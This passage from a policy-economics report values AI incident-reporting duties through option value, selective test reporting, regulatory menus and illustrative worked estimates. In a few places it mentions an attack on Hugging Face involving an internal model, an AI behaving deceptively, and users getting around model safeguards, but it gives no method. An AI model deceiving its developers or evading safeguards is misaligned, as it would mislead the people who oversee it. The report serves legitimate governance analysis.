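The two-stage rule builds on an older result about irreversible decisions. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area before anyone knew how much it would be worth if preserved. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Both found that when a step can't be undone and better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, because the decision-maker can use the information when it arrives. Comparing the step's expected costs and benefits is therefore not enough. This is the option value, or quasi-option value, in regulators' guidance on delay.

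Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods if it is safe and a loss of 60 in each if it is dangerous. After the first period, everyone learns which it is. The government can allow or restrict the technology now, and the table gives the expected total for each choice.

| | 10% chance of danger: allow now | 10%: restrict now | 20% chance of danger: allow now | 20%: restrict now |
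|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either choice is permanent | 6 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Only release is permanent | 6 | 9 | −8 | 8 |
| Only restriction is permanent | 12 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

With a 10% chance of danger, the technology is worth 3 per period on average, so a government that had to choose permanently should allow it. But if only release is permanent, the government should restrict it for one period and then allow it in the 90% of cases where it proves safe, for an expected gain of 9. With a 20% chance of danger, a government that had to choose permanently should restrict the technology. But if only restriction is permanent, it should allow the technology now and withdraw it if it proves dangerous, with an expected loss of 4 in the first period and an expected gain of 8 in the second.

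Option value can therefore justify either restriction or permission, depending on which mistake is harder to reverse. Phelan (1998), in *Environmental Health Policy Decisions*, gives an example in which option value favors delaying a rule. A pollution control has an unrecoverable cost of $5,000 per person and a 70% chance of reducing deaths. Adopting it at once is worth $2,677 per person, but waiting a year to find out whether it works is worth $3,797. If the control were 90% likely to work, waiting would add only $11. Phelan notes that irreversible benefits, such as lives saved, favor acting early, just as irreversible costs favor waiting.

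Advocates on both sides of AI policy use option-value arguments. The International Center for Law & Economics, in comments to regulators, makes one for regulatory restraint and also proposes that AI rules expire unless renewed, so that they are easier to reverse. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that if AI could transform society, governments should make radical efforts now to keep their options open. Both arguments can be right about different measures. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, nobody can recall every copy. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty later, but if it waits to impose one, it can't recover incident records that developers never kept. This favors requiring the records early if the burden on developers is small.

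The table assumes that the information arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman made a similar assumption in a 2024 model and found reasons to delay, while Joshua Gans assumed that society learns through use and found that this could justify faster adoption if adoption was reversible. If people learn only through use, the government learns nothing by restricting the technology in the 10% case. It would then allow the technology in the second period for an expected gain of 3, compared with 6 from allowing it at once.

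A small test can provide the information without a permanent commitment. If 1% of people use the technology in the first period and this reveals whether it is safe, the expected total is 9.03. Guerreiro and colleagues leave out this possibility when they consider irreversible release, and their rule reduces to allowing products whose expected benefit at least equals the expected harm and forbidding the rest. But a developer could test a model on its own servers before publishing the weights, and the case for doing so is strongest when release is permanent.

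*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for learning both through use and through waiting. It recommends a limit on how far a technology may advance, which the regulator adjusts as it learns, and shows that such a limit works whatever the firm's preferences or way of learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo reach a related result in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) for regulatory sandboxes, programs that let firms try products under supervision. They find that the regulator should move the sandbox's limit only when its own beliefs change, and shouldn't relax it because a firm says it has privately learned that its product is safe.

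*Technology Speed Limits* also concludes that a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments now seems premature, because more powerful models had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack weakens the first reason, but people also learned a good deal from it.

### What developers do when reports bring rules

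In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the developer can't hide test results. Real developers run most of their own tests, so besides testing less when they expect stricter rules, they can choose which results to report.

A developer that chooses which test results to report can leave a regulator nearly as badly off as if there had been no testing. For the hypothetical regulator in the first section, one test was worth 4.6 when the chance of danger was 10%. Three independent tests of the same quality would be worth 6.3 if the developer had to report them all. If it reports only the cleanest result, a dangerous model gets a bad report only when it fails all three tests, and the value falls to 2.9. With ten tests and only the cleanest reported, the value is 0.2. Under this kind of selective reporting, more testing makes the regulator worse off, even though the developer never states anything false.

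Developers' published reports leave out results that would help outsiders judge a model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) surveyed companies' safety reports and found that the reports rarely gave results both with and without safeguards. Someone who sees only the results with safeguards can't tell what the model could do if a user got around the safeguards. A forum post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, particularly for biological and cyber risks.

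Companies have an incentive to hide results from regulators, but none of this proves that they are doing so. *On closed-door AI safety research*, another forum post, suggests that companies may hold back safety research because of publicity or regulation, but that lack of time and minor results probably explain most of what goes unpublished.

Approval rules can reverse the incentive, much as penalty defaults do for chemicals. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain that a drug company tests more than it otherwise would because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) demands stronger evidence than the company itself would require. The company also has a reason to keep the agency's trust because it will need approval for its next drugs.

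But this depends on the regulator knowing which tests took place. Drug companies must register a drug with the FDA before testing it on people, and hospitals and outside scientists take part in the trials. An AI developer can run a test privately in an afternoon. Carpenter and Ezell give other reasons why drug-style approval is a poor fit for frontier AI. The product is hard to define, the possible harms are less well known than a drug's side effects, and several organizations may take part in building and releasing one system. They think better testing methods and experience with other AI rules could reduce some of these problems. Requiring developers to register each dangerous-capability test before running it, and then report every result, would directly address selective reporting.

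### Offering developers a choice of terms

The Harvard economist Roland Fryer argues in *The Economics of Regulating AI* (Wall Street Journal, March 2026) that uniform mandates are the wrong tool. He says regulators can't see a developer's true costs, motives or daily conduct, and developers behave strategically because they know this. In his view, laws such as New York's RAISE Act therefore produce paperwork but reveal little. Fryer would instead offer companies a menu of regulatory terms, designed so that each company's choice reveals how risky that company is.

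One such menu has two tracks. A developer can accept full inspection by a certified auditor in return for lighter rules, or it can keep its secrets and accept strict liability, paying for any harm it causes even without negligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit costs 2 and a developer that fails it loses 50. A safe developer has a 2% chance of failing the audit and a 5% chance of causing harm of 100. For a dangerous developer, those chances are 90% and 40%.

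| Expected cost to the developer | Audit | Liability, if it can pay in full | Liability, if it can pay at most 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 3 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Dangerous developer | 47 | 40 | 20 |

If developers can pay in full, the safe one chooses the audit and the dangerous one chooses liability, so the regulator can tell them apart. But if developers can pay at most 50, both choose liability, and the regulator learns nothing from the choice and receives no audit. This weakness is serious for AI because the harms that most worry legislators are larger than any company could pay for. Designing a choice that separates safe developers from dangerous ones is a standard problem in mechanism design, the study of rules that lead people with private information to act as the designer wants. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies the same theory to AI regulation in general.

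Another difficulty is that a menu can reveal only what developers know. A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe will choose the audit, and only the audit can then uncover the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues make the same point about regulation in general, though they don't mention Fryer. In their view, developers and regulators are both uncertain and honestly disagree, so testing is valuable because it produces information that neither has. They don't see extracting information that a developer already has as the central problem.

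Even when the menu works, the dangerous developer ends up on the track with the least disclosure. The regulator learns that the developer is risky but not why, so it can't warn other companies or write a better rule. A menu would be safer if every developer had to report incidents and could choose only the remaining terms.

Fryer's best example also concerns a different kind of law. He says he works with companies that abandoned hiring algorithms because of legal exposure, even though the algorithms chose candidates more on merit than people did. Illinois prohibits uses of AI in hiring that have discriminatory outcomes, so his example is evidence about a vague restriction on use. A duty to report a cyberattack within 72 hours gives a developer much less reason to abandon a useful product.

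### Reporting at release or on a schedule

Both the two-stage rule and many disclosure duties treat release as the moment when risk begins. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that developing a model and using it inside the company can also endanger the public. It therefore recommends testing earlier and forecasting future models' capabilities, rather than adding more tests just before release. The attack on Hugging Face fits this argument, since the more capable of the two models involved was internal.

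A deadline at release can also make the tests worse. Developers compete to release models quickly, so staff who must finish a safety report first will be under pressure to rush it. A company might keep a model internal for longer to postpone the report, so officials would know less about its most capable model.

Regular reports avoid these problems because they don't delay particular releases and can cover models that the public never sees. SB 53's confidential summaries of internal-use risk, normally due every three months, already work this way. But a model may go into use just after a report, and officials then have to judge it by an earlier model's results. That is reasonable only if progress is gradual and developers leave a safety margin.

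The margin depends on how fast models improve. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100 on some test, and scores rise by 10% a month. With quarterly reports, a developer should add safeguards once a model scores 75, because its successor could reach 100 by the next report. If scores rise by 20% a month, the developer should add them at 58. A sudden jump in ability could exceed either margin, so developers should also have to report between deadlines when an internal model is much more capable than anything they have released.

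Customers and regulators can still learn about the particular model on sale from a release report. But OpenAI would not have had to mention its internal model in a release report on GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. A quarterly report for April to June could have covered the German website and RubyGems incidents.

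## A worked estimate for an AI incident-reporting duty

EPA, CISA and the Commerce Department each estimated the burden of their reporting rules but not the value of the reports. A rough estimate of that value needs five numbers: the chance that a technology is dangerous, the harm it would do if so, the cost of a rule that would prevent the harm, how often reports would come from dangerous technologies, and how often they would come from safe ones. This section uses the numbers from the regulator example in the opening, with harm and cost in billions of dollars. The numbers in that example and its variations are illustrative.

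The base case keeps the 10% chance of danger, with a harm of $100 billion and a rule that costs $15 billion. The reporting duty has a 70% chance of producing a timely report if the danger is real and a 10% chance of a false alarm if it isn't.

The government adopts the rule only when a report arrives, so the calculation is:

value of reports = chance of a true alarm × harm prevented − chance of any alarm × cost of the rule

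= 7% × $100 billion − 16% × $15 billion = $4.6 billion

### Changing one assumption at a time

| Change from the base (illustrative) | Calculation | Value, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% × 100 − 16% × 15 | 4.6 |
| Government acts on only half of the reports | 50% × 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 30% of the harm happens before the government acts | 7% × 70 − 16% × 15 | 2.5 |
| All of the harm happens before the government acts | No reason to adopt the rule | 0 |
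| High threshold that catches 10% of dangers and gives no false alarms | 1% × 100 − 1% × 15 | 0.85 |

The value reaches zero once about 66% of the harm has happened. The rule costs $15 billion however late it comes, so after that point, adopting it in response to a report would cost more than it could be expected to save.

These losses compound. If the government acts on half of the reports and 30% of the harm occurs before it acts, the duty is worth $1.25 billion, about a quarter of the base value.

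The high threshold resembles the one in a law such as SB 53, which mostly requires reports of events that have already hurt people. In this example, a report under such a law is conclusive, but nine out of ten dangers never lead to a report.

### How likely the danger has to be

The value of the duty also depends on the government's prior. The next table compares the base duty with the high-threshold one.

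| Prior chance of danger (illustrative) | Base duty, $ billion | High-threshold duty, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 0.85 |
| 15% | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 5.7 | 0 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |

The base duty has value only for priors between about 2.5% and 35%. Its value is highest at 15%, where the expected harm equals the cost of the rule and the government is indifferent between adopting the rule and not. Above 15%, the government would adopt the rule even without reports, and the duty helps by letting it drop the rule if no reports arrive.

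At priors below about 2.9%, the high-threshold duty is worth more than the base duty, because someone who thinks AI is probably safe will dismiss a noisy report but not a conclusive one. This gives some support to the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that disclosure mandates sometimes fail to produce useful information and that focusing on critical incidents would work better. But the amounts are small, with the high-threshold duty worth $85 million at a 1% prior.

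The lower limit of 2.5% applies to a single report. Suppose instead that the duty runs for two periods, with the same probabilities of a report in each. At a 1% prior, reports in both periods would raise the probability of danger to 33%. That is enough to justify the rule, so the duty would be worth $270 million instead of nothing. At a 10% prior, the second period adds only about $600 million to the duty's value, because one report is already enough to justify the rule.

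This assumes the two reports are independent. The government learns little more from several reports of one flaw than from the first, so somebody has to work out which incidents share a cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that merely collecting incident information doesn't reduce risk, and describes the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage.

### A small chance of a catastrophe

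Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance of a $10 trillion harm, and the rule still costs $15 billion. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the government should adopt the rule at once. If it waited and no report came, the probability of danger would fall to 0.34%, but the expected harm would still be $34 billion, more than twice the cost of the rule. The government should regulate with or without a report, so the reports are worth nothing for this decision.

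Perfect information would still be worth almost $15 billion, because it would nearly always show that the rule was unnecessary. The duty would have to catch more than about 87% of dangers, instead of 70%, without raising more false alarms, for the absence of a report to justify going without the rule.

A government that assumed no reports meant no danger would do worse than one with no reporting duty. Its expected loss would be $31.6 billion, compared with $15 billion for simply adopting the rule. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes related failures in evaluations: a dangerous ability may go undetected, or people may misunderstand its significance or let other priorities override an accurate result.

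The reports are worth zero only if the rule is cheap compared with the expected harm. If the only effective rule cost $150 billion, perhaps because it stopped some development altogether, the government would not adopt it on a 1% chance of danger but would adopt it after a report, and the reports would be worth $54 billion. Reports about catastrophic risks are therefore most useful for deciding on drastic measures, and the prospect of receiving them is a poor reason to postpone cheap measures.

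Real governments may also fail to adopt a rule that is plainly worth its cost. If this government would do nothing about the $10 trillion risk until a report arrived, the duty would lower its expected loss by $68 billion, even with the $15 billion rule. As with EPA's target-risk regulator, most of that value arises because the government refuses to act on its prior.

Economic models suggest that such a refusal would be a serious mistake. In some scenarios in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even very small risks of extinction. For any large economy, that is far more than $15 billion.

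### How large a direct effect would have to be

If the government never adopts a rule, a reporting duty can reduce harm only by changing how developers behave. In the base case, the expected harm is $10 billion, so the duty would have to cut it by 46% to match the $4.6 billion that the reports are worth to a government that uses them.

That figure is high. It happens to equal the whole fall in reported releases during the first 11 years of the Toxics Release Inventory, and publication probably caused only part of that fall. But the required direct effect is much smaller if the reports are less useful: 25% if 30% of the harm comes before the government acts, 23% if the government acts on half of the reports, and 8.5% with the high threshold. At a 1% prior, the base reports are worth nothing, so any direct effect is worth more.

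One duty can also have both effects. If developers' extra care cuts the chance of danger by 20%, the direct effect is worth $2 billion, and the value of the reports falls from $4.6 billion to $3.4 billion because there is less danger left to discover. If the cut is about 29%, the direct effect and the reports are each worth $2.9 billion, and with larger cuts the direct effect is worth more. Above about 75%, the reports can no longer change the decision.

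Costs can change the ranking too. Suppose companies spend $20 million a year on the duty and the government spends $80 million, for a total of $1 billion over ten years. That is probably too high. Writing reports under the Commerce Department's proposal would have cost companies less than $500,000 a year at CISA's hourly rate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main office for understanding advanced AI, currently has a budget of $15 million. The think tank IFP estimates that the center needs at least $84 million a year for all its work on AI readiness, and reports would be only part of that.

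After subtracting $1 billion in costs, the base duty has an expected net benefit of $3.6 billion, and the high-threshold duty has an expected net loss of $150 million. A duty that relied on publicity would need few officials to study the reports. If it cost only the companies' $200 million, it would have to cut expected harm by 2% to cover its cost, and by 38%, rather than 46%, to match the base duty's net benefit.

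In the catastrophic case, the duty's direct effect, greater care by developers, is most valuable if the government cannot act. Without a rule, each 1% cut in an expected harm of $100 billion is worth $1 billion, enough to pay for the whole duty. If the government has adopted a rule that prevents all of the harm, there is none left for greater care to prevent.

### Finding the real inputs

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends starting with the decision that an evaluation will inform, then identifying the threat, the abilities a model would need to carry it out, and the level at which those abilities become dangerous. The same order suits a reporting duty, because an analyst who starts with a list of alarming incidents may end up with reports that nobody can use.

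The example has one decision-maker, but real reports have several readers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending safety information to government, industry and civil society. Developers could then manage risks better, and policymakers could design more targeted rules. An analyst would have to calculate the gain from each reader's decision separately and add the gains only where they don't overlap. For example, if a warning leads every developer to fix a flaw, a later rule against that flaw prevents little further harm.

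Several government bodies may also have to agree before a rule takes effect. If a legislature, a governor and a court each have an independent 80% chance of supporting the rule after a report, the chance that all three do is 51%, close to the half assumed in the second row of the first table. Expert surveys could help estimate these chances. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* had 24 US experts assess 11 kinds of measure over three rounds in early 2025, and they grew more skeptical as the rounds went on. The findings suggested that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. In a new survey, experts could estimate how likely each body would be to act after a particular kind of report, taking account of the incidents of 2026.

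Giving an agency power to act on what it learns would directly raise the chance of action. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes an agency that would investigate the causes of the most serious incidents and could then require all relevant AI providers to improve their security. If this power raised the chance of action from 50% to 90%, the value of the base duty would rise from $2.3 billion to $4.1 billion.

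An analyst could estimate the share of dangers that produce a report by applying the proposed definition to past incidents, though there are still very few to use. If a definition missed all four of OpenAI's known incidents from 2026, the true share it catches could still be as high as about 50% at the usual 95% confidence level, and higher if the four had a common cause. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries, which could supply rough comparisons.

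The false-alarm rate may be harder to estimate, because it requires knowing how often harmless models produce the same events. Working this out from a list of incidents also requires knowing how many models were in use and for how long. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports strong interest within government in estimates of how common incidents are, even if the estimates are only lower bounds.

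An analyst can estimate the delay from the dates of past incidents, discoveries and official actions. The main findings of The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) include late detection and response capacity that exists only on paper. These findings suggest using a long delay and a low chance of action in the estimate.

A few scenarios represent the size of the harm more honestly than a single figure. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) uses four scenarios to explore how different costs of accidents, misuse and disruption would affect the net benefits of AI. Compliance costs are the easiest input to find. The American Enterprise Institute's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* tests whether language models can estimate them more realistically than agencies do.

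### When people disagree about the prior

Surveys are unlikely to settle the prior. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of concerned experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while a skeptical group, mostly people with excellent forecasting records, put it at 0.12%. The two groups spent eight weeks reading and discussing the question, but their estimates hardly moved closer together.

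Using those two figures as priors in the example gives opposite answers in the two cases:

| Value of the base duty, $ billion (illustrative) | 20% prior | 0.12% prior |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion harm | 5.7 | 0 |
| $10 trillion harm | 0 | 6.9 |

For the smaller harm, the duty is valuable to the concerned group, because silence could persuade them to give up a rule they would otherwise adopt. The skeptics would ignore even a positive report. For the larger harm, the concerned group would keep the rule whatever happened, while a report could persuade the skeptics to adopt it. (An existential catastrophe would cost far more than $10 trillion. With a large enough harm, both groups should adopt a $15 billion rule at once.)

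Averaging the two priors would hide this disagreement. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) recommends calculating the value under every prior that the evidence allows and reporting the whole range. If priors from 1% to 20% are all defensible in the $100 billion case, the duty is worth between zero and $7.7 billion. The value is highest at a prior of 15%, so an analyst who checked only 1% and 20% would miss it.

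Iskandar separates this range from the value of information to someone with a particular method for acting under disagreement, such as a cautious official who judges every option by its worst expected result across the range. That official would adopt the rule if there were no reports, and would value the reporting duty at $5.7 billion. In other problems, this figure can exceed the value under any single prior, so an analyst should report it separately.

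### Published attempts to measure the value

Published studies have estimated the value of several related things, but none gives a dollar value for an AI reporting duty. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the value of a one-month pause in AI development when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. This value of time would be an input to the cost of delay.

*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) comes closer to valuing evidence, though its data concern materials and toxic chemicals. It compares relying on a benchmark alone with buying an extra measurement whenever the benchmark leaves a decision unclear. For one material property, the extra measurements were worthwhile if each cost less than about 21% of the cost of a wrong decision. For toxicity, the limit was about 1%. A regulator could use the same method to decide when to demand another evaluation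 from a developer, if it could estimate the cost of a wrong decision about an AI model.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) made the closest attempt for AI in *Conditional Trees*. They asked eight skilled forecasters and 11 experts how likely various events were, and how much each event would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They used the answers to calculate each event's "value of information" as a percentage of the maximum possible. A score of 100% would mean that learning whether the event happened removed all of a person's uncertainty about extinction.

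The event most like a reportable incident was a costly one after which developers or experts concluded that a leading company's AI had behaved deceptively. It scored 0.98% with the forecasters and 0.85% with the experts. The highest-scoring event by 2030 was AI systems preventing many people from voting, moving freely or using their money, which scored 3.55% with the forecasters and 1.26% with the experts. The samples were tiny, and a single forecaster accounted for most of the 3.55%.

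These scores measure changes in belief, so they can't be read as the value of a better decision. The same measure can be applied to the illustrative reports, with a harm of $100 billion:

| Dangers caught | False alarms | Prior | Share of uncertainty removed | Value for the decision, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 10% | 26% | 4.6 |
| 70% | 10% | 1% | 18% | 0 |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 7% | 0.85 |
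| 30% | 10% | 10% | 4% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 1.2% | 0.35 |

The second report removes 18% of the uncertainty and is worth nothing, because the government would do the same thing either way. The fourth removes less uncertainty than the third but is worth more, because it changes the decision more often.

Judging by the scores, the base example looks optimistic. Its report removes 26% of the uncertainty, while McCaslin and colleagues' respondents expected a deceptive-AI incident to remove about 1%. The report in the last row is about as informative as that incident, and it is worth $350 million, well below the assumed $1 billion cost of the duty. The comparison is loose, since an incident may reveal much more about whether next year's models can be contained than about extinction by 2100. But an analyst who assumes that reports would catch 70% of dangers with few false alarms needs good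 evidence for that assumption.
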